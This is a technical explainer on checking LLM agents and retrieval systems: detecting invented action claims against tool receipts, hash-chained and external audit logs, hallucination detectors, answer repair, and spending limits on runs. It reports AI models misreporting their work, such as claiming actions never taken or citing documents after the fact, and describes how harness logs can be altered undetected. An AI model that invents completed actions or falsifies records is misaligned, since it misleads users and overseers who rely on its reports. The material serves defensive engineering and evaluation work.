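Before a reply reaches the user, a small classifier looks for sentences that claim a completed action, such as "I've cancelled the appointment". Rules then search the same turn for a successful receipt with a matching action and target. If there is none, the reply fails the check and the software writes a message asking the model to correct it.

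Epistemic Guard was right on 93.2% of 250 test cases, with a median delay of 18 milliseconds. Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter language model that Maxwell used as a judge, was right on 86.8%. However, 100 of the cases came from chats without tools, so they had no receipts to match. Maxwell also revised the matching rules after first scoring the cases, so they weren't a blind test of the final version.

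The results on 60 live runs with real receipts are more informative. Epistemic Guard caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of 34 sound replies, a false-alarm rate of 38%. Its accuracy was 76.7% and the Mistral judge's was 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The receipts reduced false alarms, since without them the same software flagged 71% of the sound replies.

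Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names the rules didn't cover, such as `execute_sql`. The other seven flagged honest reports that the agent had tried something and failed. Maxwell accepts many false alarms because each one leads only to a retry, while an undetected invention could corrupt a customer's or patient's records. That makes sense for an unfamiliar tool name, which a developer can add to the rules. Sending back an honest report of failure is more worrying, because the model might replace it with a less honest one.

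The separate program also records only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can run shell commands or use a built-in web tool can act without leaving a receipt.

### Why a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete

A signature protects a single receipt, but someone could still delete or reorder receipts. A hash chain helps reveal this because each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so a change to an old entry alters every later hash. Anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. If nobody outside has a copy, whoever controls the log can rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

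A hash chain can't show that an entry was false when the harness wrote it, or that the harness failed to write one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding harness so that it left the model's reply out of its record in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The harness's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

A separate ledger, kept by a program outside the harness, exposed all of these alterations. It recorded the traffic between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. Dai and colleagues checked the harness's record against the ledger for missing messages, which the harness had omitted, and for extra ones, which it had invented or altered. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

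Gaps also occur without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its records lacked tool calls that the model had requested, for this and one other reason.

Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal altered records. When Dai and colleagues used models as readers, one flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones, while another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

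A missing span proves that an agent invented a tool result only if the log would have recorded the call had it run. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example. A firm's signed agent log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing mail, delivered four from the agent's account. All the signatures are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route the log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account.

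A run in which an agent sent an unrecorded email can leave the same log as a run in which it sent none, so the log alone can't show which happened. Zhao recommends that an auditor report such a case as undecidable and name the record that would settle it. For important actions, the firm should have another system, such as the mail gateway, keep its own record, and should routinely compare that record with the log.

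*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. A payment company, for example, would carry out the payment, encrypt a receipt for the agent's owner, sign it and file it in a transparency log. The log would return proof that it holds the entry. The owner could later find all receipts filed under the agent's access token and compare them with the agent's own log. The scheme is hard to introduce because every service the agent uses must cooperate.

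### What a valid receipt leaves open

A receipt is evidence that a tool returned a certain output, but the output may be wrong. The people-search service that Li and colleagues tested returned no vice presidents because it didn't recognise a search term, and a receipt for that call would still have been valid.

The harness may also have made the wrong tool call. In Mrs Hale's case, it left Zocor out of the interaction check. The receipt would still have a valid signature and record that the checker found no interactions, so the claim that clarithromycin doesn't interact with her medicines could pass as fully verified. Basu's receipts hold only a hash of the arguments, so an engineer would need the saved arguments to notice that Zocor was missing.

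A receipt also doesn't show that an inference is sound. NabaOS checks only that the facts behind an inference appear in a receipt. If the laboratory's three messages are all urgent and the assistant concludes that Mrs Hale is getting worse, the harness can confirm that the messages exist, but Dr Lee still has to read them to check whether the conclusion is right.

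## How are answers checked against the documents that were retrieved?

A program can easily compare a price in an answer with one in a tool's output. Comparing an answer with retrieved documents is harder, because the answer may word a fact differently or mix an invented detail with true ones in the same sentence. The usual method is to split the answer into claims and compare each claim with the passages in the retrieval trace. The harness can then release the answer, mark the doubtful claims, repair them or withhold the answer.

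### Checking an answer claim by claim

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker of this kind and illustrates it with a question about the rules of a free trial. The model's answer contains five claims.

| Claim | Evidence in the company's policy | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Only new users qualify | Contradicted |
| Users need no verification | Users must prove their identity first | Contradicted |
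| The trial lasts 14 days | The same | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend it once, by 7 days | Three separate sentences, read together | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | None | Unsupported |

The checker works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, keeping details such as "not", dates and amounts. It doesn't see the passages, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
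2. The model compares each claim with the passages in overlapping blocks of 25 sentences, because it could miss a small contradiction in a long text.
3. The model checks each claim again against all the passages at once. The claim about the extension may need this step, since its evidence could be spread over several blocks.
4. Ordinary code combines the labels. One contradicted or unsupported claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

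The main benchmark for such checkers is RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 texts that six language models generated from supplied documents. The texts include answers to questions, news summaries and descriptions of businesses. Human annotators marked the words that the documents didn't support.

On a relabelled sample of 408 texts, 84.5% of the answers that Yu and colleagues' checker flagged were faulty (precision), and it found 71.8% of the faulty answers (recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.776. With a single prompt asking for the unsupported words, the same model (GPT-4o mini) had an F1 of 0.727 for detecting faulty answers, which is not much worse. But its F1 for locating those words was only 0.081, against 0.404 for the full procedure. Splitting an answer into claims therefore mainly helps locate the fault, which is necessary before a harness can mark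 or repair it. Each check cost about one US cent.

RAGTruth's original labels are incomplete. Relabelling the 408 texts raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the whole test set and found 1.68 times as many faulty texts. When a detector correctly flags an error that the first annotators missed, the flag is counted as a false alarm, so scores based on the original labels can understate detectors' precision.

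The harness also has to give the support checker the right evidence. In Mrs Hale's case, the two passages in the prompt don't support the claim that clarithromycin doesn't interact with her medicines. If the support checker also receives the tool results, the claim passes because the interaction checker returned a wrong result. If it receives the omitted passage C as well, it might detect the conflict with her medication list, provided it can identify Zocor as simvastatin.

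### Telling a failed search from a misread passage

The label "contradicted" suggests that the model misread a passage, while "unsupported" can mean that the search failed or that the model added a detail. The next step in finding the cause is to check how far the needed passage got through the pipeline. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) includes three possibilities, which need different fixes.

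| Where the needed passage was | What failed | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| In the document collection, but ranked too low | The search | A better query or ranking |
| In the search results, but not in the prompt | The harness's selection | Room for more passages |
| In the prompt | The model's reading | A clearer prompt, a better model or fewer distracting passages |

Passage C belongs in the middle row. Making room for it means including extra passages, which can make it harder for the model to pick out the right one. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers this as one explanation for its finding that better retrieval doesn't always produce better answers.

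The trace lists only what the search returned, so if the passage is absent from it, an engineer has to look for the passage in the collection. Software can do this in a test where the right answer is known. *RAGExplorer* (2026), for example, runs a fixed sequence of checks and assigns each wrong answer one main cause. It sets the threshold for its retrieval check at 70% rather than 100% because models often answer correctly from partial evidence.

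In live use, a person or another model has to judge whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes that a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer, so a high search score doesn't show that the passages were sufficient. It proposes judging this before the model writes anything, so that the harness could search again if they weren't.

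*Sufficient Context* (2024) reports that models often gave a false answer instead of saying "I don't know" when the retrieved passages were insufficient, and that they abstained less often with retrieved passages than without any. They also made mistakes when the passages were sufficient, so answers need checking even after a good search.

The cause of a failure is harder to find when an agent searches several times and each query depends on earlier results. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted a fault at a known step of three-step searches by Claude Haiku 4.5 and let the agent continue. A method that looked for missing evidence picked step one in 96% of all failures. It therefore identified the faulty step in 91% of failed runs when the fault was in step one, but never when it was in step two or three. An LLM judge and a method that tried out repairs found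 only 25 to 48% of the later faults. An engineer should treat the first suspicious search in such a trace as only a possible cause and rerun the agent with that search corrected.

### How the detectors work

An entailment model, trained on pairs of texts, takes a passage and a claim and returns a score that estimates whether the passage supports the claim. These models are often small enough for a company to run on its own computers, which matters if the documents are confidential.

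*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) is a similar verifier with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It writes out its reasoning, labels the claim and gives a justification that cites the document. On claims from RAGTruth, it had a balanced accuracy of 84.0% (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and grounded claims). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more general model, scored 86.1%. Without the written reasoning, HalluGuard's score fell by 21.8 points.

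An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the retrieved passages, the answer and an instruction to look for unsupported statements. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict, but the result depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

A probe uses the numbers that a language model computes internally while it reads. Earlier probes examined the model that wrote the answer, so a developer had to train a new one after changing models and couldn't use one at all with a model available only through a provider's service. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) avoids this by using a separate model, the observer, which works as follows:

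1. The observer reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, but writes nothing.
2. At a layer near the middle of the observer, software collects the internal numbers for each token of the answer and averages them. This gives one list of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the observer.
3. The software puts the numbers on a common scale and compresses them to 512 values, called `x`.
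4. A logistic regression turns these into a probability: `P(unsupported) = 1 / (1 + e^-(w·x + b))`. The weights `w` and the constant `b` come from training on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth texts.

Rathmayr and colleagues ran several detectors on the 2,700 texts in RAGTruth's test set. One detector, LettuceDetect, is a small model trained to mark individual unsupported words. AUROC again measures ranking, in this case how well each detector ranks faulty texts above sound ones.

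| Detector | AUROC | F1 | Delay per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (MiniCheck, 0.8 billion parameters) | 0.663 | 0.577 | 131 ms, on an older graphics card |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5, 3 billion) | 0.661 | 0.239 | 41 ms, on a different machine |
| Word-level detector (LettuceDetect-large) | 0.864 | 0.792 | 81 ms |
| Probe, 3-billion observer | 0.879 | 0.738 | 60 ms |
| Probe, 14-billion observer | 0.894 | 0.763 | 198 ms |
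| 14-billion probe and LettuceDetect-large, averaged | 0.924 | 0.820 | At least 198 ms |

The accuracy scores are comparable because every detector received the same texts. The delays for the entailment model and the judge can't be compared with the others, which were measured on one type of graphics card. The last delay assumes that both detectors run at once without slowing each other down, and in a trial the measured delay was a third higher. Published scores for older probes aren't comparable with those in the table, because their developers tested them on the output of one model at a time. The table's scores are for the mixed output of six models, which makes the task easier because some of the models hallucinate far more than others. The combined detector scored 0.924 on the mixed output but averaged 0.896 within each model's output.

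The judge and the smaller probe use the same 3-billion-parameter model, so the model's internal numbers contained information missing from its verdict. But Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one simple prompt, with small models, and describe the judges' scores as a lower limit, so the result doesn't show that probes beat a strong judge.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, gave an LLM judge a fairer test, using a carefully written prompt. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.694 on their new benchmark, TRIVIA+, and did about as well as detectors trained on labelled examples. Its F1 fell to 0.621 on source texts longer than 5,000 characters, and all the other detectors also did worse on long texts.

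Chen and colleagues also explain why some published scores are much higher. One trained detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a benchmark whose errors a model produced on request, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models made by accident. Deliberate errors evidently have a recognisable style, so a vendor's score on them is a poor guide to how well a detector will work in use.

A detector can also learn patterns in its training data that are unrelated to truth. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that such patterns in RAGTruth may correlate with its labels. When Rathmayr and colleagues applied their probes to HaluEval without retraining, the AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 for answers to questions but only 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries. A clinic should therefore test any detector on a few hundred answers from its own system,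 labelled by its staff.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose 300 of an assistant's 10,000 answers (3%) contain a hallucination. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Sound | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags, about one in three, are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because far more answers are good than hallucinated. In general, `precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))`, where the base rate is the share of answers that are hallucinated.

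In RAGTruth's test set, the base rate is about 35%, and nine out of ten flags from the same detector would be correct. Precision and F1 scores from the benchmark therefore don't carry over to an assistant that rarely hallucinates. Rathmayr and colleagues saw the F1 of the 14-billion probe fall from 0.763 to about 0.40 on texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo, of which about 10% were faulty.

Bergeron and colleagues tested HalluGuard on 16,311 claims, of which 1,266 (about 8%) were hallucinated. It caught 984 of these but also wrongly flagged 1,396 sound claims, so only 41% of its flags were right, even though its balanced accuracy was 84.0%.

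Such a detector can still be useful. In the invented example, 3% of all answers are bad, but only 0.65% of the answers it doesn't flag are bad. Whether that justifies the 485 false alarms depends on what the harness does with a flag. A small warning next to a sound sentence takes the reader a few seconds to check, while withholding 485 sound answers could make people stop using the assistant. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the false alarms but miss more bad answers.

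### Why repairing answers can look better than it is

Repair seems to avoid this choice, because the reader still gets an answer. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) tested repair on 916 RAGTruth texts that a detector had flagged. A program split the texts into 7,926 claims, and the verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. Claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair.

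One text contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the 15 years but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim. Substitution replaced it with a sentence from the source. Rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison", as an editor probably would have. When a substitute or a rewrite failed a further check, the program tried a simpler repair, and deleted the claim if nothing else worked.

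Three language models then judged whether the repaired texts still contained anything unsupported. For each judge, the table gives the percentage-point drop in the share of texts it called hallucinated.

| Repair | Claims kept | Fall, by Qwen | Fall, by Llama | Fall, by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Substitute source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

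Deletion scored best with every judge. The size of the effect varied widely between judges, and the largest figures come from a judge that was the same model as the verifier. That model may have scored the repairs highly partly because they removed content it had already flagged.

The metric favours deletion because it counts a text as hallucinated if it contains at least one unsupported statement. Deleting a claim can remove such a statement and will rarely create one, whereas a rewritten claim can itself be judged unsupported. The metric ignores the loss of true statements, so a blank page would get a perfect score. If the clinic's assistant writes "She can take it, but she must stop the simvastatin first", and the verifier wrongly rejects the second half, deletion leaves "She can take it". That answer is dangerous, but a judge could still pass it because the guideline does allow the drug.

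The share of claims kept doesn't measure quality either. In one text, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a source sentence calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming", and this counted as content kept. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't ask people which version they found most useful, so their study can't show which repair is best.

The verifier often rejected sound claims. RAGTruth's annotators had marked 176 of the 916 texts as free of hallucination, but the program still edited 83.5% of these. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each text it edited. On the claims that the researchers could match to the human labels, the verifier's precision was 0.401 and its recall 0.858. This is the base-rate problem again, since only 17% of those claims were unsupported and the verifier wrongly flagged about 27% of the sound ones. An average text had almost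 nine claims, so few sound texts would get through unedited.

Yu and colleagues found many errors that RAGTruth's annotators had missed, so some of those edits were probably justified, but the study can't show how many. A team that wants to repair answers automatically should have people read a sample of the edits made to answers that were already sound, and count both the correct statements lost and the errors removed.

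### Outdated and wrong sources

A support check compares an answer with the retrieved documents, so it passes a false claim if a document contains the same mistake. It can't replace a correctness check. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters on answers from a university policy assistant. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model and the raters scored 0.40 on whether the passages supported an answer, but only 0.14 on whether it was correct.

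Outdated documents cause the same problem. If the search returns last year's guideline and the model quotes it accurately, every claim has support even though the answer is outdated. A record of which documents have replaced which can help, but these records are often incomplete.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how a gap in the record affects judges. They used internet technical standards, whose publisher lists every replacement. The judges saw an answer that cited an old standard, along with the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its successor. When they were also given a correct line from the record, they caught nearly every outdated citation. In 24 cases the researchers then removed the replacement from the record, so that it wrongly listed the old standard as in force.

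| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The judges followed the record even though they were given the evidence against it. When warned that the record might be incomplete, all the judges except Gemma recovered most of the catches they had lost. The warning also brought back false alarms about older standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced.

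It may be better to run the two checks separately. Ordinary code can look up the cited document in the record, and the judge can read the documents without seeing the result of that lookup. Separate checks still fail if the search returns only the old document, because the judge then has nothing to compare it with.

### Citations added afterwards

A model may recall a fact from training and then cite a retrieved document that supports it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls such a citation correct but unfaithful. The text looks the same whether the model took the fact from the document or from training, so the study examines the model's internal components to tell the two cases apart.

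Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. For example, one mode of the system in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) matches generated citations to the closest passages. Models also add citations afterwards without being designed to. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training search agents with rewards for correct answers didn't reduce the rate.

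If a model answers from memory and cites a document that agrees, a support check passes the citation, and a reader can still use it to confirm the fact. But if the document changes, as when a clinic halves a recommended dose, the model may keep giving the old answer. Developers can test for this by changing a number in a retrieved passage and checking whether the answer changes too.

A citation can also name a real document but the wrong place in it. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested how well AI agents find errors in legal citations. Nearly all of them found more than 80% of the invented cases, but none reliably noticed wrong page references. About a fifth of the court opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which would have made some wrong page references impossible to find.

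### Answers given without retrieval

If the harness retrieved nothing, a judge has no passages to compare the answer with and has to rely on what it learned in training.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) tested this on AuthenHallu, a set of 800 questions and answers from real chats in 2023. Human annotators found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. The best of six openly available models, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64. It missed about a third of the hallucinated answers, and about a third of its flags were wrong. Letting several models vote didn't improve on this. People found the task hard too, and one annotator's labels scored against another's had an average F1 of only 0.74. The models tested are well behind today's best, so a current judge may do better.

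Another approach estimates the risk from the internals of the model that wrote the answer. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a score for this, also called HalluGuard but unrelated to Bergeron and colleagues' verifier. The score combines an estimate of how well the model represents the subject with an estimate of how much small disturbances grow as the model writes. A company can compute it without any documents, but not for a model whose internals the provider keeps private.

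The harness can also search for evidence after the model has answered. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), retrieved passages made every judge more accurate on all four sets of questions. An 8-billion-parameter judge gained the most, rising from 44% to 88% accuracy on one set. If the harness logs these passages, it should record that the search came after the answer, or an engineer may assume the model read them before answering.

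## How do limits on steps, tokens and spending stop a run?

An LLM application makes extra model calls when it searches again, repairs an answer or has a second model judge it, and an agent can keep making them for hours. A budget limits how many steps, tokens, dollars or seconds a run may use. The harness keeps count and refuses the next call when too little of the budget is left. The harness has to enforce the budget because in an agent the model chooses whether to continue.

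### Why later steps cost more

The harness usually resends the whole transcript at every step. Suppose the first prompt has `P` tokens and every step adds `d` more, made up of the model's reply and the tool's result. The first call sends `P` tokens, the second `P + d` and the third `P + 2d`. Over `n` steps, the total is:

`input tokens = nP + dn(n − 1)/2`

If `P` is 5,000 and `d` is 2,000, ten steps use 140,000 input tokens and fifty use 2.7 million. Five times as many steps therefore take about 19 times as many tokens. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens, the cost rises from $0.70 to $13.50.

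Caching part of the prompt reduces the price. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) gives Anthropic's rate for cached tokens as a tenth of the normal one. If every repeated token came from the cache, the fifty-step run would cost about $1.81, with 103,000 tokens charged at the full rate and the rest at a tenth of it. That is still ten times the cost of the ten-step run with caching. Caching doesn't change the number of tokens, so a token limit stops the run at the same step with or without it.

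A step limit alone doesn't bound the number of tokens, because it doesn't limit `d`. If a tool returns a 100,000-token document at step two of a ten-step run, the harness sends that document in each of the eight remaining steps, which adds 800,000 tokens to the bill. A harness therefore also needs a token limit, and preferably a limit on the size of each tool result.

### Loops that no limit covers

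Most agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, offer a step limit. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a program to search the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. The program reported 74 such loops, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. That is under 1% of the projects, but the program can find only loops visible in the source code.

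One of the loops is in Bisheng, an open-source project that can use models from the provider Moonshot. Its code adds each web search to the transcript and calls the model again as long as the finish reason is "tool calls". The code has a break command, but it exits only a smaller loop inside the main one, so the main loop ends only when the model stops requesting searches. Hou and colleagues point out that developers who set a limit may set it too high or put it around the wrong part of the code.

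Developers can also declare a limit without enforcing it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found this fault in their own harness, where all 69 sample tasks had a declared time limit. The harness displayed and logged each limit but checked it only between attempts. One task with a 120-second limit ran for over 300 seconds in a single attempt, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

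Fixing this exposed a second mistake. In 65 of the tasks, the limit was 60 seconds in total for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each, while real agents took a median of 48 seconds per turn. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a scripted worker that finished in 0.4 seconds. For every limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it, because a limit without such a test can't be relied on to stop a run.

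### A catalogue of overspending

Khan's catalogue, published in June 2026, documents 63 confirmed cases of overspending when limits were missing or failed. The cases date from 2023 to 2026 and come from 21 agent frameworks and related projects.

Khan searched the issue reports of popular open-source projects on GitHub that either offered some kind of budget setting or already had a report of runaway spending. Searching for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" gave 167 candidates, of which Khan kept 110. The 110 are the 63 confirmed cases, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control and 5 borderline entries.

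The table sorts all 110 by main cause.

| Main cause | Entries | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs hidden or misreported | 22 | 9 |
| A growing prompt or transcript | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control at all | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the framework silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

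A second person coded the entries independently. The two coders agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request (kappa 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This check didn't cover the separate grouping that produced the figure of 63. The coders agreed less on the causes (kappa 0.44), partly because many cases have more than one cause, so the counts in the table are a rough guide.

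One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss reported. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code because of a loop in the step that shortens long transcripts. In the Mastra framework, the problem was the component that observes the agent, which could send up to two million tokens to its model in one call. Monitoring that relies on a model therefore needs its own budget.

Developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two of a report, but by then at least one user had paid for them.

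The catalogue can't show how common overspending is. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported it, searched for words that describe it, and had no count of the runs that stayed within budget. The catalogue also leaves out closed products such as Cursor. In a second sample, chosen by popularity alone, 12 of 20 projects had at least one possible case of overspending. This supports the claim that the problem recurs across projects, but one person coded the whole sample, mostly from the title and first comment of each report.

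### Reserving the cost before each call

A harness that adds up costs after each call notices an overrun only when the money has gone. To prevent that, it can reserve the money first:

1. It estimates the most the call could cost, from the length of the prompt and the longest reply it will allow.
2. It compares this with the balance. If the estimate is higher, it refuses the call and sends nothing.
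3. Otherwise it deducts the estimate and makes the call.
4. It reads the actual usage from the provider's response and refunds the difference.

Suppose a run has $1.00 left, input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $25 per million. The next prompt has 40,000 tokens, and the harness allows a reply of up to 4,000. The call could cost $0.20 for input and $0.10 for output, so the harness deducts $0.30. The reply uses only 800 tokens, which cost $0.02, so the harness refunds $0.08 and the balance is $0.78.

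A provider may charge for a call even if it fails or times out, so Khan's software keeps the whole reservation. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that holds the reservation until it can establish what happened.

Khan compared reservation with five other setups on a task that makes an agent retry repeatedly, with a spending cap of two cents. Three of the setups used the step limits of common frameworks, and two checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 of their runs, and reservation never did. The runs were almost identical because they used temperature 0, so they are closer to one test than to 30. Reservation also stayed within the cap in a further 160 runs at several temperatures, which are better evidence.

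Step limits did especially badly in a related test, allowing spending of up to roughly fourteen times the cap, because they count calls rather than dollars. Reservation is simple to build. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates worked as well as Khan's full library.

Providers also offer spending limits for whole accounts. A faulty harness can't bypass these limits, but they can't restrict one agent within a run or cap total spending across several providers. Khan recommends using both account limits and harness limits.

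### When sub-agents share a budget

Even a careful check fails if two agents can read the balance at the same time. Suppose an agent splits a task between two sub-agents that share $1.00, and each needs to make an $0.80 call.

| Moment | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $1.00, so the call fits | | $1.00 |
| 2 | | Reads $1.00, so the call fits | $1.00 |
| 3 | Makes the call | Makes the call | $1.00 |
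| 4 | Records $0.80 | | $0.20 |
| 5 | | Records $0.80 | −$0.60 |

Suppose two sub-agents share a $1.00 balance and each needs to make a call estimated at $0.80. If both check the balance before either cost is deducted, both calls go through and they spend $1.60. This is a race condition, the same type of bug that logged out Cursor's customers. To prevent it, the harness must check the balance and deduct the estimate in one operation that nothing can interrupt. Once sub-agent A reserves $0.80, only $0.20 is left, so B can't make its call. The harness could instead divide the money in advance, but with $0.50 each, neither sub-agent could afford its call.

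Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and shared a cap of 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent. Every call cost 23 units. Without a lock on the balance, all three calls went ahead in each of 30 runs, at a total cost of 69 units per run. With a lock, only one went ahead, because the harness had estimated 31 units per call and two calls at that estimate would have exceeded the cap. Their actual cost would have been 46 units. When Khan divided the 60 units equally, the harness refused all three calls because each share was only 20 units. With a cap of 100 units, equal shares were large enough for all three.

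Khan's library uses Rust, a programming language that can prevent a program from copying a value, so code that lets two sub-agents use the same budget won't compile. This protects against a forgotten lock, but a correctly locked counter in Python also stayed within the cap. With either approach, an application that runs on several servers also needs a shared record of the balance.

### Why estimates can be too high or too low

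An estimate has to cover the worst case, so it is usually well above the actual cost. Khan's default method estimates the cost from the text's length in bytes and applies a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times. An adaptive version reduced the median to 2.1 times. Counting tokens with the provider's tokenizer brought the reservation to within about 10% of the actual cost, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

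High cost estimates make the harness block calls that the budget would cover. In a live test with 40 tasks and a cap of five cents, it completed 22 tasks and blocked 18, leaving about a fifth of the money unspent. Some of the 18 had to be blocked, since running all 40 tasks would have cost about 7.3 cents. High estimates also tie up money in prepaid accounts. Khan estimates that a company running 1,000 sessions a day at $0.50 each could have to reserve $3,000 a day for $500 of actual use.

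Hidden reasoning can make the estimate too low. Some models generate reasoning tokens before the visible reply, and providers charge for these tokens even if they don't return them. Khan reports 5 to 50 hidden tokens for every visible one, and says a call's output limit doesn't cover them. If the 800-token reply in the earlier example came with 20,000 hidden tokens, the output would cost $0.52, but the harness had reserved only $0.10 for it.

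Providers differ on whether the output limit covers reasoning, so a developer should check each one. If the limit does cover reasoning, it has to be high enough for the longest reasoning the task needs, which increases the reservation. If it doesn't, the developer can set a separate reasoning limit where the provider offers one and add it to the estimate.

The refund also depends on the provider's usage report. Four bug reports for the framework Pydantic AI describe missing or wrong figures, and a reply that a user cancels halfway may never produce a final count. In Khan's simulations, 67% of sessions exceeded the cap when providers reported half the true usage. When they reported a fifth, every session exceeded it, by an average of 138%. Comparing the harness's total with the provider's bill after every three calls reduced that average overrun to 23%.

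### Limiting attempts and repairs

A harness can also limit how many times an agent may attempt a task. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' harness, each attempt ends with a check of the result, such as a set of software tests. The harness stops when the check passes or the attempts run out.

It stops earlier if several attempts in a row change nothing. The number of such attempts it tolerates is the no-progress window. With a cap of ten attempts and a window of three, an agent that is stuck from the start stops after three attempts, and one that gets stuck after four useful attempts stops after seven. In general:

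`attempts ≤ min(m, w + j)`

Here `m` is the cap, `w` is the window and `j` is the last attempt that changed something. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the formula with a scripted worker, and it matched the number of attempts every time. At 48 seconds per turn, stopping seven attempts early saves nearly six minutes and the cost of the model calls.

The window works only if the harness can detect whether an attempt changed anything. An earlier version compared the files with a copy from the start of the run instead of one from the previous attempt. Once the agent had changed one file, every later attempt looked productive, so the window never stopped a run. Pointless edits could also keep a run going, so the cap is still needed to end it.

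A sudden stop can waste everything the agent has done if it leaves no notes, because the next run starts from the same point and may hit the same limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore reserve part of the time limit for a written handoff. With a limit of 1,000 seconds and a reserve of 100, the agent stops working after 900 seconds and has up to 100 to write down what it tried. Adding the reserve on top would raise the true limit to 1,100 seconds, more than the operator approved. The agent writes no handoff when a person uses the emergency stop.

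A run can exceed its time limit only to finish a check, which the harness never interrupts because an unfinished check gives no verdict. By default, a check may take as long as the limit itself, so a run can last up to twice the declared limit.

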